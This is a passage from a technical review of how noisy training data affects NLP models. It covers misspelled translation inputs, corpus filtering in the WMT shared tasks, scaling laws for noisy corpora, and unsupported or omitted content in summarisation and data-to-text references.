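A model that reads single characters or bytes should cope better, since a typo changes only one or two of its tokens. *Fully Character-Level Neural Machine Translation without Explicit Segmentation* (2016) reported that such a model could handle a few spelling mistakes. When Belinkov and Bisk tested the same model on text with two letters swapped in nearly every longer word, its German score fell from 30.0 to 5.7. Like many character-based models, it uses filters that recognise short letter sequences, and one typo breaks several of them.

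Another model averaged the vectors of a word's letters, which makes their order irrelevant. It scored 27.5 on German whether or not the letters were scrambled, about 7 points below the ordinary model's score on clean text. Keyboard typos still reduced its score to 3.3.

At larger scale, character models do better than subword models on misspelled text. In *Why don't people use character-level machine translation?* (Libovický, Schmid and Fraser, 2021), the training data had more than 110 million sentence pairs, nearly half of them back-translations. For English to German, the subword model scored 31.5 BLEU on clean news and the best character model 29.1. On text with simulated typos, the character model scored 0.515 on chrF, a measure of overlap in short character sequences, and the subword model 0.464. Libovický and colleagues found no other consistent advantage for character models, and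 they cite earlier work in which these models took about five times as long to train and run.

The trade-off again depends on how messy the text is. In the experiment by Passban and colleagues, the English-to-German subword model did better when 5% of words were misspelled, and the character model did slightly better when 10% were.

A subword model can also get some of the benefit if each word is split in different ways during training. With this method and no misspellings in the training data, *BPE-Dropout* (2019) reports gains of 0.5 to 1.5 BLEU on clean text and 1.6 to 2.3 BLEU on text with about 10% of source words misspelled.

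### Large models without special training

Many of these results come from small systems, and larger ones need less help with misspellings. Peters and Martins swapped two letters in between 10% and 100% of the words in a test set, then estimated how many COMET points, on a scale of 0 to 100, a model would lose if every word were corrupted this way. For English to German, a small single-pair model lost 73.6 points. NLLB, a multilingual translation model with 3.3 billion parameters, lost 22.5, and GPT-3.5 lost 3.9. On clean text, the three models scored within four points of each other.

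Size alone does not explain this. Two multilingual models were about the same size (1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters), but one was almost as fragile as the small model and the other was nearly as robust as the larger NLLB. Peters and Martins do not identify the cause or test whether huge web corpora already contain enough accidental misspellings to have the same effect as artificial ones, which is one possibility. Training in many languages may also help, since *Is Robustness Transferable across Languages in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation?* (2023) finds that resistance to character errors can carry over from one language to another, more readily between related ones.

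### Misspelled targets

There is little direct evidence on misspellings in the target. The experiments on misspelled sources leave the targets clean, and so does research on grammatical error correction, where a model learns to turn faulty text into correct text. *Byte-Level Grammatical Error Correction Using Synthetic and Curated Corpora* (2023), for example, compares byte and subword models for correcting Icelandic. Bansal and colleagues did put random characters into targets, but together with deleted words and mismatched sentences. Misspelled targets matter particularly for language models, because in pretraining the model learns to predict the text itself, including every misspelling.

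In principle, scattered misspellings in training data should do little harm to the output of beam search, which favours probable outputs, because the correct spelling of a word is usually more common than any one misspelling. The most probable of Yoshida and colleagues' imagined stories had no spelling errors for the same reason. A misspelling would replace the correct spelling only if it were more common.

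The closest experiment tested errors from optical character recognition (OCR), the software that turns scanned pages into text. In *OCR Improves Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages*, Ignat, Maillard and colleagues (2022) added typical OCR errors to Khmer, Pashto and Tamil sentences, paired them with machine-made English translations, and fine-tuned a multilingual model to translate from English into each language. BLEU barely changed with up to 4% of characters wrong, although nearly one in five five-letter words would contain an error at that rate.

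The kind of error also mattered. With 20,000 training sentences, wrong letters lowered BLEU by about 2 points at a 10% error rate and 6 points at 20%. Missing or extra characters had almost no effect at 10% and lowered BLEU by 2 points at 20%. The most common missing or extra character was a space, so many of those errors left every letter correct.

A model produced the English side from the sentences in the other language, so the English may have inherited some of the damage. The experiment therefore can't separate the effects of bad targets and bad sources, but it suggests that a faulty target text is often better than none. In a separate test, Ignat and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 30,000 sentences that OCR software had read from Nepali books, and its English-to-Nepali score rose by about 7 BLEU points.

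## Whether more data or better filtering makes up for noise

A developer with a noisy corpus can collect more data of the same quality, hoping that the model learns to ignore the faults, or remove the bad pairs and train on the rest. Most of the experiments described so far each used only one corpus size, so they can't show which works better. Bansal and colleagues trained Transformers on English–German corpora of up to 512 million sentence pairs, and their results allow a rough comparison.

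### How the loss falls as the corpus grows

Bansal and colleagues measured the loss (NLL) on held-out text and found that it followed this formula closely:

L(D) = α(D⁻¹ + C)^p

D is the number of training pairs in millions, and L(D) is the loss after training on them. The constant α sets the height of the curve and is close to the loss at one million pairs. The exponent p sets how steeply the loss falls as the corpus grows. C represents the model's limits and is smaller for larger models.

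With a small corpus, D⁻¹ is much larger than C, so the loss is limited mainly by the amount of data. At an exponent of 0.28, doubling the corpus then cuts the loss by about 18%. With a very large corpus, D⁻¹ is close to zero, so the loss approaches αC^p and adding more pairs barely lowers it. The shift between these two cases happens at around 1/C million pairs, which is about 16 million for the model in the noise experiments when it trains on clean data.

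Suppose two corpora have the same exponent p but different values of α, with α₁ for the worse corpus and α₂ for the better one. While the amount of data limits performance, the worse corpus needs (α₁/α₂)^(1/p) times as many pairs to reach the same loss, whatever that loss is. Bansal and colleagues found that a common exponent fitted clean, filtered and artificially corrupted data.

The table shows losses calculated from their fitted coefficients. The first three rows come from an in-house corpus and the others from ParaCrawl, so the two groups are not comparable.

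| Training data | 1 million pairs | 8 million | 64 million | 256 million | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.01 | 1.20 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Noise in the source | 2.27 | 1.36 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Noise in the target | 3.01 | 2.19 | 2.01 | 1.99 | 1.98 |
| ParaCrawl, unfiltered | 2.52 | 1.50 | 1.09 | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| ParaCrawl, contrastive selection | 2.27 | 1.39 | 1.07 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
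| ParaCrawl, Bicleaner | 2.17 | 1.34 | 1.05 | 1.01 | 0.99 |

### Filtering a large crawl

For the ParaCrawl experiment, Bansal and colleagues first removed duplicates, very long sentences and text in the wrong language, which left about 750 million pairs. They compared this "unfiltered" corpus with two filtered versions. The first contained the roughly 300 million pairs that passed the threshold of Bicleaner, which combines hand-written rules, a language model's fluency score and a classifier trained to recognise translations. The second contained the top half of pairs as ranked by contrastive data selection. This method scores each pair with two translation models, one of which has had extra training on a trusted corpus, and favours pairs that are more probable under that model than under the other.

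Filtering with Bicleaner lowered α from 2.501 to 2.130, with a common exponent of 0.278. The unfiltered corpus therefore needs (2.501/2.130)^(1/0.278), or about 1.8 times as many pairs, to reach the same loss. For contrastive selection, the multiple is 1.5. The advantage of filtering shrinks as the corpora grow and is gone at 256 million pairs, the largest size in this experiment.

However, Bicleaner discarded 60% of the pairs, so it takes 2.5 raw pairs to produce one filtered pair. If 1.8 raw pairs are worth one filtered pair, the discarded data is worth more than the improvement from filtering. For a crawl of 8 million pairs, the formula gives a loss of 1.50 for training on everything and 1.62 for training on the 3.2 million pairs that Bicleaner would keep. Such filtering saves computing time because the model learns more from each pair, but someone with a small crawl and enough time to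 train on all of it would do better not to filter.

This applies to a crawl that had already been through a language check, which probably removed most of the copied and wrong-language targets. The multiple of 1.8 is also approximate. Bansal and colleagues found that chance variation between training runs can shift the exponent by about 0.02, which would change the multiple to 1.7 or 1.9.

### Faults that more data does not offset

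More data did not make up for the artificial noise. A model trained on noisy sources at first needs about 1.5 times as many pairs as one trained on clean data to reach the same loss, and its loss levels off at 1.00 instead of 0.87. Noisy targets are much worse. Training on 64 million pairs with noisy targets gives about the same loss as training on one million clean pairs, and unlimited data would lower that loss only from 2.01 to 1.98.

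Bansal and colleagues report one curve for each side and apparently applied all three kinds of corruption to the same corpus, although they don't state this. So the curves can't show which kind did the most harm.

The reason the loss stays high is also unclear. The model may have been too small, or this kind of noise may disrupt training whatever the model's size. Part of the loss must come from the probability the model assigns to random characters. When one character in ten is random, this adds about 0.6 to the loss on a six-letter word, and more data will not reduce that amount.

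### Random and systematic faults

Bansal and colleagues call random errors independent noise and systematic ones dependent noise. Suppose a tenth of the German targets have a random wrong word where "Ausschuss" (committee) should be. "Ausschuss" still gets 90% of the probability, and more data makes that estimate more precise. If every target instead has "Kommission" there, more data makes the model more certain of the wrong word.

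Many real errors are closer to dependent noise. When a target is copied from the source, the source determines every word of it, and matching software repeatedly makes the same kind of near-match error, as in the pair with the two prime ministers.

Bansal and colleagues tested dependent noise with back-translation, where errors depend on the sentence being translated. For example, a model that has never seen a sentence about animals will make systematic errors when translating one. The researchers translated the German side of their clean corpus into English with four models of different sizes, then trained English-to-German models on the results. Only the English sources contained translation errors, because the targets were the original German sentences.

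With back-translations, the exponent relating loss to data size fell to about 0.2, compared with 0.27 for the original pairs. When the amount of data is the limit, halving the loss takes about 13 times as much data with the original pairs and more than 30 times as much with back-translations. The gap widens as the corpora grow, so no fixed multiple of back-translated data can make up the difference.

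Random and systematic source noise lead to similar losses in a small corpus. At one million pairs, the fitted loss is 2.27 with randomly corrupted sources and 2.24 with the best back-translations. With unlimited data, the fitted loss falls to 1.00 with random errors but only to about 1.16 with the back-translations. Larger back-translation models gave a lower loss but the same exponent, and with the smallest model the loss levels off at about 1.34.

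Back-translation can still be worthwhile in practice, because developers normally add it to human translations. In this experiment it replaced them.

### Scoring sentence pairs

From 2018 to 2020, WMT ran a yearly contest in corpus filtering. The organisers released a noisy crawl, participants scored every sentence pair, and the organisers trained the same kind of system on each participant's highest-scoring pairs, up to a fixed number of words. *Findings of the WMT 2018 Shared Task on Parallel Corpus Filtering* (Koehn, Khayrallah and colleagues, 2018) reports on the first contest, in which 17 teams filtered a billion words of raw German–English ParaCrawl.

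The winner of both neural categories was a method by Junczys-Dowmunt (2018), in *Dual Conditional Cross-Entropy Filtering of Noisy Parallel Corpora*. It scores a pair in four steps:

1. Train one model from German to English and another from English to German on a million clean pairs.
2. Calculate how badly the first model predicts the English sentence from the German one, as a loss per word (H₁), and how badly the second model predicts the German from the English (H₂).
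3. Add the difference between the two losses to their average: |H₁ − H₂| + ½(H₁ + H₂).
4. Convert the result, s, into a score between 0 and 1 by taking e⁻ˢ.

For example, a good translation might have losses of 1.5 and 1.7, which give a score of 0.17. Two unrelated sentences might have losses of 6.0 and 6.4, and a score of about 0.001.

The difference term lowers the score of pairs in which one sentence is much easier to predict than the other, such as a long German sentence matched with "Thank you very much". The English is a common phrase and easy to predict (say 2.0), but it doesn't help to predict the German (6.0). The average alone would give this pair a score of 0.018, which is higher than the unrelated pair's, and the difference term cuts this to 0.0003.

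Junczys-Dowmunt tested each part of the method by selecting 100 million words from the crawl and training a system on them alone. The table shows BLEU on a set of news articles.

| Training data | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Clean WMT data, no ParaCrawl | 33.9 |
| Random ParaCrawl pairs | 16.2 |
| Random pairs, both sides in the right language | 26.6 |
| Best-scoring pairs, both sides in the right language | 35.1 |
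| The same, without the difference term | 33.8 |
| The same, without the average term | 31.7 |
| Best-scoring pairs, no language check | 15.4 |

The language check, a freely available program, rejected nearly 70% of the pairs. It raised the score by 10.4 points, and Junczys-Dowmunt no longer found copied sentences in the output. This supports the estimate that copied and untranslated text caused most of the damage when Khayrallah and Koehn added raw ParaCrawl to their corpus. But misaligned pairs clearly matter too when a crawl is the only training data, since the scoring method added another 8.5 points.

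Without the language check, the scoring method did slightly worse than random selection. Junczys-Dowmunt attributes this to the method scoring pairs of identical sentences as excellent translations. Herold and colleagues found that LASER similarity has the same weakness.

With both parts in place, the selected web data beat the clean WMT data by 1.2 points. A further filter that favoured sentences resembling news raised the score to 36.0. The test set was also news, so some of this gain may not carry over to other text.

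### Scoring without much clean data

The dual method needs clean pairs to train its two models, and small languages have few. Partly for this reason, *Parallel Corpus Filtering via Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) uses GPT language models, which need no translations for training, to choose pairs that read like general text.

The 2019 contest used Nepali and Sinhala, where the clean data was mostly Bible translations, software messages and film subtitles. The best entry, described in *Low-Resource Corpus Filtering using Multilingual Sentence Embeddings* (Chaudhary, Tang and colleagues, 2019), combined several scores, including the dual method. The most useful score was LASER, which turns each sentence into a vector and compares the vectors.

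Raw similarity is biased because some sentences are similar to many others. Margin scoring corrects for this by dividing a pair's similarity by the average similarity of its two sentences to their nearest neighbours in the other language. If a stock phrase and its supposed translation have a similarity of 0.92, but their average similarity to their neighbours is 0.91, the margin score is only 1.01. A more distinctive pair with a similarity of 0.85 and a neighbour average of 0.70 scores 1.21. A filter that requires a raw similarity of 0.9 would keep the first pair and reject the second.

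Sloto, Thompson and colleagues (2023), in *Findings of the WMT 2023 Shared Task on Parallel Data Curation*, compared the two measures on Estonian and Lithuanian web pages. Over four test sets, a system trained on pairs chosen by raw similarity averaged 20.6 BLEU, and one trained on pairs chosen by margin averaged 23.0. Two teams that applied extra filters to the raw-similarity pairs reached about 21. Part of the margin system's gain may come from using each sentence only once, since the raw-similarity data could contain the same sentence in several pairs.

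Another approach is to train a classifier on clean pairs and deliberately spoiled ones. *Findings of the WMT 2020 Shared Task on Parallel Corpus Filtering* (Koehn, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2020) describes a Huawei entry of this kind, which was one of the two best among teams that only filtered. It started from a pretrained Transformer and needed at most 10,000 clean pairs, with ten times as many spoiled ones.

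Huawei's bad pairs were hard to spot. Some matched a sentence with the neighbour of its real translation, and others with a sentence that was 60% similar to it. These pairs resemble the misalignment in real crawls more closely than shuffled sentences do, and Meng and colleagues found that four other filters failed on such realistic pairs.

### How much of a crawl to keep

After scoring the pairs, a developer has to decide how many to keep. The next table gives scores for one leading entry per language at different subset sizes. The 2018 scores are averages over six test sets and the others come from Wikipedia text, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

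| Contest | Crawl (million words) | Neural BLEU by subset size (million words) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, German–English | 1,000 | 10: 28.6; 100: 32.1 |
| 2019, Nepali–English | 59 | 1: 6.9; 2: 5.9; 5: 2.5 |
| 2019, Sinhala–English | 61 | 1: 6.4; 2: 6.5; 5: 4.0 |
| 2020, Pashto–English | 12 | 2: 8.4; 3: 9.4; 5: 9.5; 7: 8.8 |
| 2020, Khmer–English | 58 | 2: 9.3; 3: 10.3; 5: 11.0; 7: 10.1 |

The German–English systems usually did best when trained on about 100 million words, a tenth of the crawl. Their scores fell sharply at 150 and 200 million words, but much of the drop was an artefact of how some teams had scored the data. These teams gave the same low score to nearly all the sentence pairs they expected the organisers to leave out, so the extra pairs were chosen almost at random.

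The Nepali result is the clearest case of more data doing harm. Koehn, Guzmán and colleagues (2019) report in *Findings of the WMT 2019 Shared Task on Parallel Corpus Filtering* that the best entry's neural system scored 6.9 BLEU when trained on one million words, and lost almost two thirds of that score when the subset grew to five million. Phrase-based statistical systems trained on the same entry's selections improved from 4.2 to 4.6, well above the neural score at five million words. The neural systems were Transformers, so the newer design did not prevent the drop. All the scores are very low, however, and a system at 6.9 BLEU is of little practical use.

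Bansal and colleagues found that extra data can replace filtering, which seems to contradict the Nepali result, but the conditions were very different. The five-million-word Nepali subset held about 116,000 pairs, while they worked mainly with corpora of at least half a million pairs. The quality of the extra data probably matters even more. By their formula, five times as much data makes up for an α up to 57% higher. Unfiltered ParaCrawl had an α only 17% higher than the Bicleaner version, so the extra Nepali pairs were probably much worse than ParaCrawl's. The comparison is loose, because the formula predicts loss and the contest measured BLEU.

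Removing too much data also lowers scores. In 2020, reducing the Khmer subset from five million words to two million lowered the score by 1.7 points, and increasing it to seven million lowered it by 0.9. Koehn and colleagues repeated each training run on the five-million-word subsets three times, and the scores differed by at most 0.3, so these drops are unlikely to be due to chance. Starting from a model already trained on ordinary text in both languages raised the scores by about three points, but five million words remained the best size for this entry.

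The exact number of sentence pairs kept matters less when the crawl is cleaner and the ranking is good. When Sloto and colleagues ranked the Estonian–Lithuanian data by margin score, training on the top 1.6 million pairs gave 20.6 BLEU on their development sets, compared with 21.2 for 3.2 million and 20.8 for 8 million.

### Useful pairs that filters lose

A filter can also make a corpus narrower. Bansal and colleagues point out that no general definition of quality exists, so a filter that learns from trusted data may favour text that resembles that data. Koehn and colleagues found that the Pashto selections made by the leading filters in 2020 mostly had about 60% of sentence pairs in common, although the systems trained on them scored within about a point of each other.

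Filtering by language identification is risky for small languages because the identifiers are less reliable. In 2020, some teams, including Huawei, decided not to use it for Pashto after mixed results. For both Pashto and Khmer, training on the whole noisy, unfiltered crawl gave better results than training on the small clean corpora, which were mostly religious texts and software messages.

Developers can also give doubtful pairs less influence instead of discarding them. For the 2018 WMT translation contest, Junczys-Dowmunt multiplied each pair's loss by its quality score, so a pair scoring 0.1 had a tenth of the usual effect. He tested this on the small recurrent model that raw ParaCrawl had harmed. Without ParaCrawl, that model scored 32.6.

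With the best 8 million ParaCrawl pairs added, weighting made little difference (34.2 against 34.0). With the best 24 million, the unweighted model fell to 30.3 and the weighted one scored 33.4. Weighting therefore removed most of the harm from a poorly chosen filtering cutoff, but the extra 16 million pairs still didn't improve the score.

Some good sentences in a crawl are paired with the wrong translation, and a filter can only discard them. In 2020, the organisers also released the original web pages, and three teams matched the sentences again before filtering. The best of them, Bytedance, repeatedly improved its word-translation scores by adding the good pairs it found to its training data. For systems trained from scratch, this raised the best Pashto score from 9.7 to 11.5 and the best Khmer score from 11.0 to 12.7. Bytedance's Pashto system also did slightly better with seven million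 words than with five million, while most systems trained on the organisers' pairs had already begun to get worse.

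## Summarisation and other tasks with unsupported references

Filters for translation data look for pairs whose source and translation don't match, but in a typical faulty summarisation pair, the summary matches the source except for a name, date or number that the source lacks.

Such references usually come from text that journalists wrote for another purpose, like the introductory sentences in XSum. *Improving Truthfulness of Headline Generation* (Matsumaru, Takase and Okazaki, 2020) examined a similar arrangement in headline datasets. In the usual version of English Gigaword, a collection of news articles, the target is the headline and the source is only the article's first sentence, on average 31 words out of 478. One headline announces that three foreign boxers are joining a British stable, but the source sentence mentions three world title contenders without giving their nationality.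 Annotators found that the first sentence supported the headline in 70.3% of 1,000 pairs, and the full article in 92.8%. Most of the headlines that the first sentence doesn't support are therefore sound summaries of the full article, which the model isn't given.

Models trained on such pairs add details that are not in the source. Given a sentence from August 2009 about a tax credit due to expire "this fall", a leading headline model dated a rise in home sales to November. *Entity-based SpanCopy for Abstractive Summarization to Improve the Factual Consistency* (2022) describes a summary that named Ivan Watson, a CNN correspondent who does not appear in the source. The model probably produced his name because it occurs with Yemen in other training articles.

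### Why ROUGE can miss the fault

ROUGE rewards every word that the output shares with the reference, including the unsupported ones. The Boots reference from XLSum was "About 200 posts are to go at the Boots site in Nottingham." Suppose one model writes "About 300 posts are to go at the Boots site in Leeds" and another writes "Boots is to cut jobs in one division over two years". The article supports only the second summary. But the first shares 10 of its 12 words with the reference and gets a ROUGE-1 score of 83, while the second scores 26. A model that imitates the references and guesses the details can outscore a more cautious one, and its score rises further whenever a guess is right.

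Across 1,936 generated headlines, Matsumaru and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.19 between ROUGE-1 and the share of a headline's words that also occur in the source. Word overlap with the source is a crude measure of support, because a good paraphrase also lowers it.

*Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) compares BART and PEGASUS, two pretrained models often fine-tuned for summarisation. After training on the same 50,000 cleaner XSum pairs, PEGASUS had the higher ROUGE-1 score (45.0 against 40.6). But an automatic classifier labelled only 84.8% of the names and other entities in its summaries as factual, compared with 91.8% for BART. The classifier also labelled thousands of entities absent from the source as factual, since an unsupported detail can still be true.

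### Retraining on cleaner summaries

If the references teach models to add details, removing the unsupported ones should make the output more faithful. Several groups have tested this by cleaning a dataset and retraining.

Matsumaru and colleagues trained a classifier to decide whether a source supports its headline, and discarded the pairs that failed. This removed 29% of the Gigaword pairs and 51% of a Japanese headline corpus. To restore the datasets to their original size, they used a model to generate new headlines for the discarded sources.

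Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, used a simpler rule. A program found the names in each XSum summary and dropped the pair if any was missing from the article. They fine-tuned BART on the remaining two thirds.

Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022), in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, traced a model's mistakes back to its training data. They fine-tuned BART on New York Times articles, picked 20 summaries that contained invented people, and corrected them by hand. They then briefly trained one copy of the model on the corrected summaries and another on the wrong ones. If the copy trained on the corrections predicted a training pair much worse than the other copy did, that pair had probably encouraged the mistakes. They trained a classifier on the 500 most suspicious and 500 least suspicious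 pairs and used its scores to choose which pairs to remove. For comparison, they also used a name-matching rule like that of Nan and colleagues to remove pairs.

| Dataset and method | Pairs removed | Overlap score, before and after | Consistency with the source, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaword headlines, classifier, then refilled | 29% | ROUGE-1: 35.80, 35.85 | Headlines that a human judge called truthful: 77%, 85% |
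| Japanese headlines, classifier, then refilled | 51% | ROUGE-1: 48.1, 45.6 | Same measure: 90%, 93% |
| XSum, name rule | 34% | ROUGE-1: 45.6, 45.4 | Names in the output found in the article: 93.6%, 98.2% |
| New York Times, name rule | 23,000 pairs | ROUGE-L: 44.5, 44.9 | Summaries with an invented person: 18.1%, 7.1% |
| New York Times, tracing from mistakes | 50,000 pairs | ROUGE-L: 44.5, 42.5 | Same measure: 18.1%, 5.2% |

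Consistency improved every time, while the overlap scores stayed about the same or fell by up to 2.5 points. Someone comparing these models by ROUGE alone would usually see no reason to clean the data.

The size of the improvement is less certain. The human judge in the headline study read 109 headlines per dataset, so the English gain amounts to nine headlines and the Japanese gain to three. The judge saw only the refilled version, so the result doesn't separate the effect of removing bad headlines from the effect of adding machine-written ones. Filtering alone raised the share of English headlines that the classifier labelled as supported from 85.8% to 91.5%, and refilling raised it to 93.6%, but the same classifier was used to select the training data.

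The XSum result has a similar weakness, because Nan and colleagues measured success by the same rule that their filter enforced. The rule ignores dates and numbers, and it accepts a full name if any part of it occurs in the article. One XSum reference states that the rugby player Jack Lam has signed for Bristol until 2018, but the article gives neither the first name nor the year. "Jack Lam" would pass because the article contains "Lam", and "2018" would pass because it is a date.

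ROUGE can fall after cleaning because the model has fewer training pairs or because it no longer imitates the habits of the references. In the New York Times experiments, the loss of data seems to be the cause. After the name rule removed 23,000 pairs, ROUGE-L rose slightly. After TracIn, an older tracing method, removed 50,000 pairs, most of which did not need removing, ROUGE-L fell by 3.4 points and invented people were almost as common in the summaries as before.

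Patterns in XSum's references also seem to matter. *Hallucinated but Factual!* divides the dataset into about 50,000 clean pairs and 150,000 possibly noisy ones, then varies their proportions while keeping the total fixed. As the share of noisy pairs grew, the models produced fewer factual entities, but their ROUGE scores tended to rise. Nan and colleagues avoided part of this problem by also removing pairs with unsupported names from the test set.

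Losing data to cleaning matters most for small languages. *mFACE* (2022) applies an automatic support check to XLSum, and in all but three of its 45 languages fewer than half of the references pass. For Scottish Gaelic, this leaves 557 of 1,313 training examples. *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (2022) still reports that models generally write better summaries when trained on smaller, filtered versions of XSum, XLSum and CNN/Daily Mail, a set of news articles with summaries of several sentences.

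### Ignoring words instead of whole summaries

Most unsupported references are partly good, so discarding them wastes data. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, kept the whole summary but trained only on the words that a detector accepted:

The loss is L = − Σᵢ Mᵢ log p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, x), where Mᵢ is 1 for a supported word and 0 for an unsupported one.

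In the Boots example, the model would no longer learn to produce "200" or "Nottingham". It would still learn to write "posts" after "About 200", because the ignored words remain in the context.

Goyal and Durrett's detector checks each grammatical link between two words of the summary against the article. They trained it on 2,000 XSum summaries in which people had marked the unsupported parts. Detectors trained on artificial errors, such as swapped names and numbers, exceeded 90% accuracy on held-out artificial errors but reached at most 54% on XSum, where guessing gives 50%. High accuracy on artificial errors is therefore little evidence that a detector will catch real ones.

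With 50,000 training examples, ignoring the flagged words lowered the share of summaries with a detected error from 74.0% to 61.4%. The same detector had selected the words to ignore, so the human evaluation is more convincing. Seven people judged summaries of 50 articles, and the share of "factual" judgments rose from 37.4% to 46.5%. Loss truncation, which skips whole examples with a high loss, reached 39.1%. Goyal and Durrett don't give ROUGE scores alongside these results, so it is unclear how much ignoring the flagged words reduced overlap with the reference summaries, if at all.

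More than half of the judgments still went against the improved model. One reason may be that Goyal and Durrett started from a version of BART that had already trained on the noisy XSum data. The detector also made mistakes. About 38% of the words it flagged were fine, and it missed about 16% of the bad ones.

Model errors also differ with the dataset. In 100 XSum summaries by BART, 60% of the errors were content that was not in the article, and the rest misrepresented it. Only 14% of the generated CNN/Daily Mail summaries contained errors, nearly all of them misrepresentations. The CNN/Daily Mail references are more reliable, which fits the idea that models learn from references to add unsupported content. But those references also copy more from the article, and a model that copies has fewer chances to add unsupported content.

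### Errors that grow during training

Goyal, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models*, saved BART and PEGASUS at ten points during fine-tuning and had each version summarise the same 800 articles. On XSum, factual errors gradually increased with training, although the researchers had expected them to become rarer. BART's ROUGE-1 score rose from 41.9 to 44.7 over the last 90% of training, so a developer who kept the version with the best ROUGE, as is usual, would have kept one of the less faithful ones.

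The order in which the model learns words suggests why. In one reference about a bomb alert, BART soon learned to predict "package", which the article supports. It learned "Party", which the article doesn't support, much later and with less confidence.

During the second half of training, Goyal and colleagues skipped the half of the words with the highest loss. This reduced factual errors and left ROUGE about the same. Skipping whole summaries with a high average loss didn't help, probably because three or four wrong words in a summary of twenty barely change the average.

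However, high loss does not reliably indicate that a word is unsupported. *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* (2024) measures the loss on named entities in five datasets. Unsupported entities had a higher loss than supported ones in four of them, but a slightly lower loss in XSum.

### How few faulty summaries are enough

Ladhak and colleagues also planted errors in XSum to see whether a model would reproduce them. They chose four places and replaced each with another, such as England with China or Australia with France. In half of the pairs where both the article and the summary mentioned the original place, they changed it in the summary but not in the article. Each swap affected between 722 and 2,383 summaries, or 0.35% to 1.17% of the training set. After training, BART made all four substitutions in its summaries of new articles.

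The errors were concentrated in a small group of articles. Only 0.35% of all summaries wrongly mentioned France, but these made up half of the summaries that should have mentioned Australia, so for those articles the wrong country was as common in training as the right one.

Peng and Jin trained a classifier on small pictures in ten categories and gave some pictures the label of the next category in the list, so the wrong labels within a category were always the same. With a third of the labels wrong, accuracy was 88.0%, about the same as with random wrong labels (89.2%). With half wrong, it fell to 40.7%, compared with 85.4% for random wrong labels. A consistent error does little harm to the model's first choice while the right answer is clearly more common, but a great deal of harm once the two are equally common.

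For summaries, the noise rate that matters is therefore the rate among similar articles. A dataset with few errors overall can still teach a model to repeat a mistake about one country, company or person. Such errors are also hard to find by sampling a few hundred pairs. Starting from five wrong outputs per swap, the tracing method of Ladhak and colleagues ranked the planted errors with an average precision of 93%, against 13% for a keyword search.

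### Descriptions that leave things out

In data-to-text generation, a model turns structured data into sentences. The best-known dataset, E2E, pairs lists of facts about a restaurant with descriptions written by crowd workers. Unlike summaries, these descriptions are supposed to cover every fact, but one description of a coffee shop omits the listed facts that its food is English and its area is riverside.

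Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019), in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, repaired the source side. A script found the facts that each description actually mentioned and rewrote the list to match. They then measured the slot error rate, which is the number of added, missing and wrong facts divided by the number of facts in the input. These are the results for a recurrent encoder–decoder on the original test set, averaged over five runs:

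| Training data | Missing facts | Added facts | All slot errors | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.8% | 0.06% | 15.9% | 63.4 |
| Only additions corrected | 13.1% | 0.01% | 13.1% | 64.4 |
| Only omissions corrected | 2.3% | 0.14% | 2.6% | 66.3 |
| Both corrected | 0.6% | 0.20% | 1.0% | 65.9 |

The crowd workers had made errors on 17.7% of the facts in the training set, by the script's count, and the model trained on the original data made errors about as often. Nearly all of the model's errors were omissions, and correcting the omissions in the training data removed most of the model's errors.

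A stronger version of the system generates several descriptions and picks the one that best matches the input. Cleaning the training data cut its error rate from 4.27% to 0.12%, while BLEU barely changed (66.4 and 66.2). Cleaning helped the plain model more than adding this selection step did. Another system's error rate fell only from 31.5% to 29.4%, so its errors must have had other causes.

Cleaning also increased the number of distinct inputs in the training set from 4,862 to 8,362, and Dušek and colleagues suggest that more varied examples may explain part of the gain. The cleaning script made mistakes in 39 of 200 pairs that they checked by hand.

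Ladhak and colleagues later found many of the faulty E2E pairs using five corrected outputs and no handwritten rules. Retraining BART without those pairs cut its slot errors from 6.1% to 2.8% and raised BLEU from 33.8 to 35.2. Removing every pair that the handwritten rules would have changed cut slot errors to 1.4%.

### Targets written by a half-trained model

Peng and Jin compared translation and summarisation using faulty machine-generated targets. For each task, they trained a Transformer on clean data and stopped it early, after about 5,000 steps. They then used it to generate new targets for the training sources, which produced poor translations and incomplete or inaccurate summaries. They replaced up to half of the human targets with this text, kept the sources clean, and trained a model from scratch for 50,000 steps.

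The translation data was a sample of WMT'14 English–German, and the summarisation data was CNN/Daily Mail. Both had 287,113 pairs, and the models had the same design and vocabulary size. The table gives the NLL on clean text and includes the GPT-2 runs with a fixed amount of training.

| Noise share | Translation | Summarisation | GPT-2, random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.55 | 3.39 | 2.87 |
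| 9% | 2.76 | 3.52 | 2.98 |
| 23% | 2.96 | 3.69 | 3.16 |
| 33% | 3.08 | 3.80 | 3.35 |
| 50% | 3.35 | 3.99 | 3.65 |

At a 50% noise share, NLL rose by 31.5% for translation and 17.9% for summarisation. Peng and Jin explain the gap by the richness of the source. Almost all the translation sources have at most 153 tokens, while the articles run to 2,343. In their account, a long source narrows down the possible outputs, which makes the task easier to learn despite the noise. They support this with a bound from learning theory:

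m ≥ c₀ (1/ε · log 1/δ + d/ε · log 1/ε)

Here m is the number of clean examples needed, ε the error allowed, δ the accepted chance of failure, c₀ a constant, and d the VC dimension, a measure of the complexity of the functions to be learned. A richer source is supposed to lower d and therefore m. Peng and Jin don't calculate d for either task, so the bound restates their explanation without testing it.

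The percentage rises in NLL, 31.5% for translation and 17.9% for summarisation, make the gap between the tasks look much larger than it is. The summarisation model started from a higher NLL, so the same absolute rise is a smaller percentage. A rise of 0.6, for example, would be 24% for translation and 18% for summarisation. The actual rises were 0.80 and 0.61. Because NLL is a logarithm, these rises mean that noise multiplied the perplexity by 2.2 for translation and by 1.8 for summarisation, so it still harmed summarisation less.

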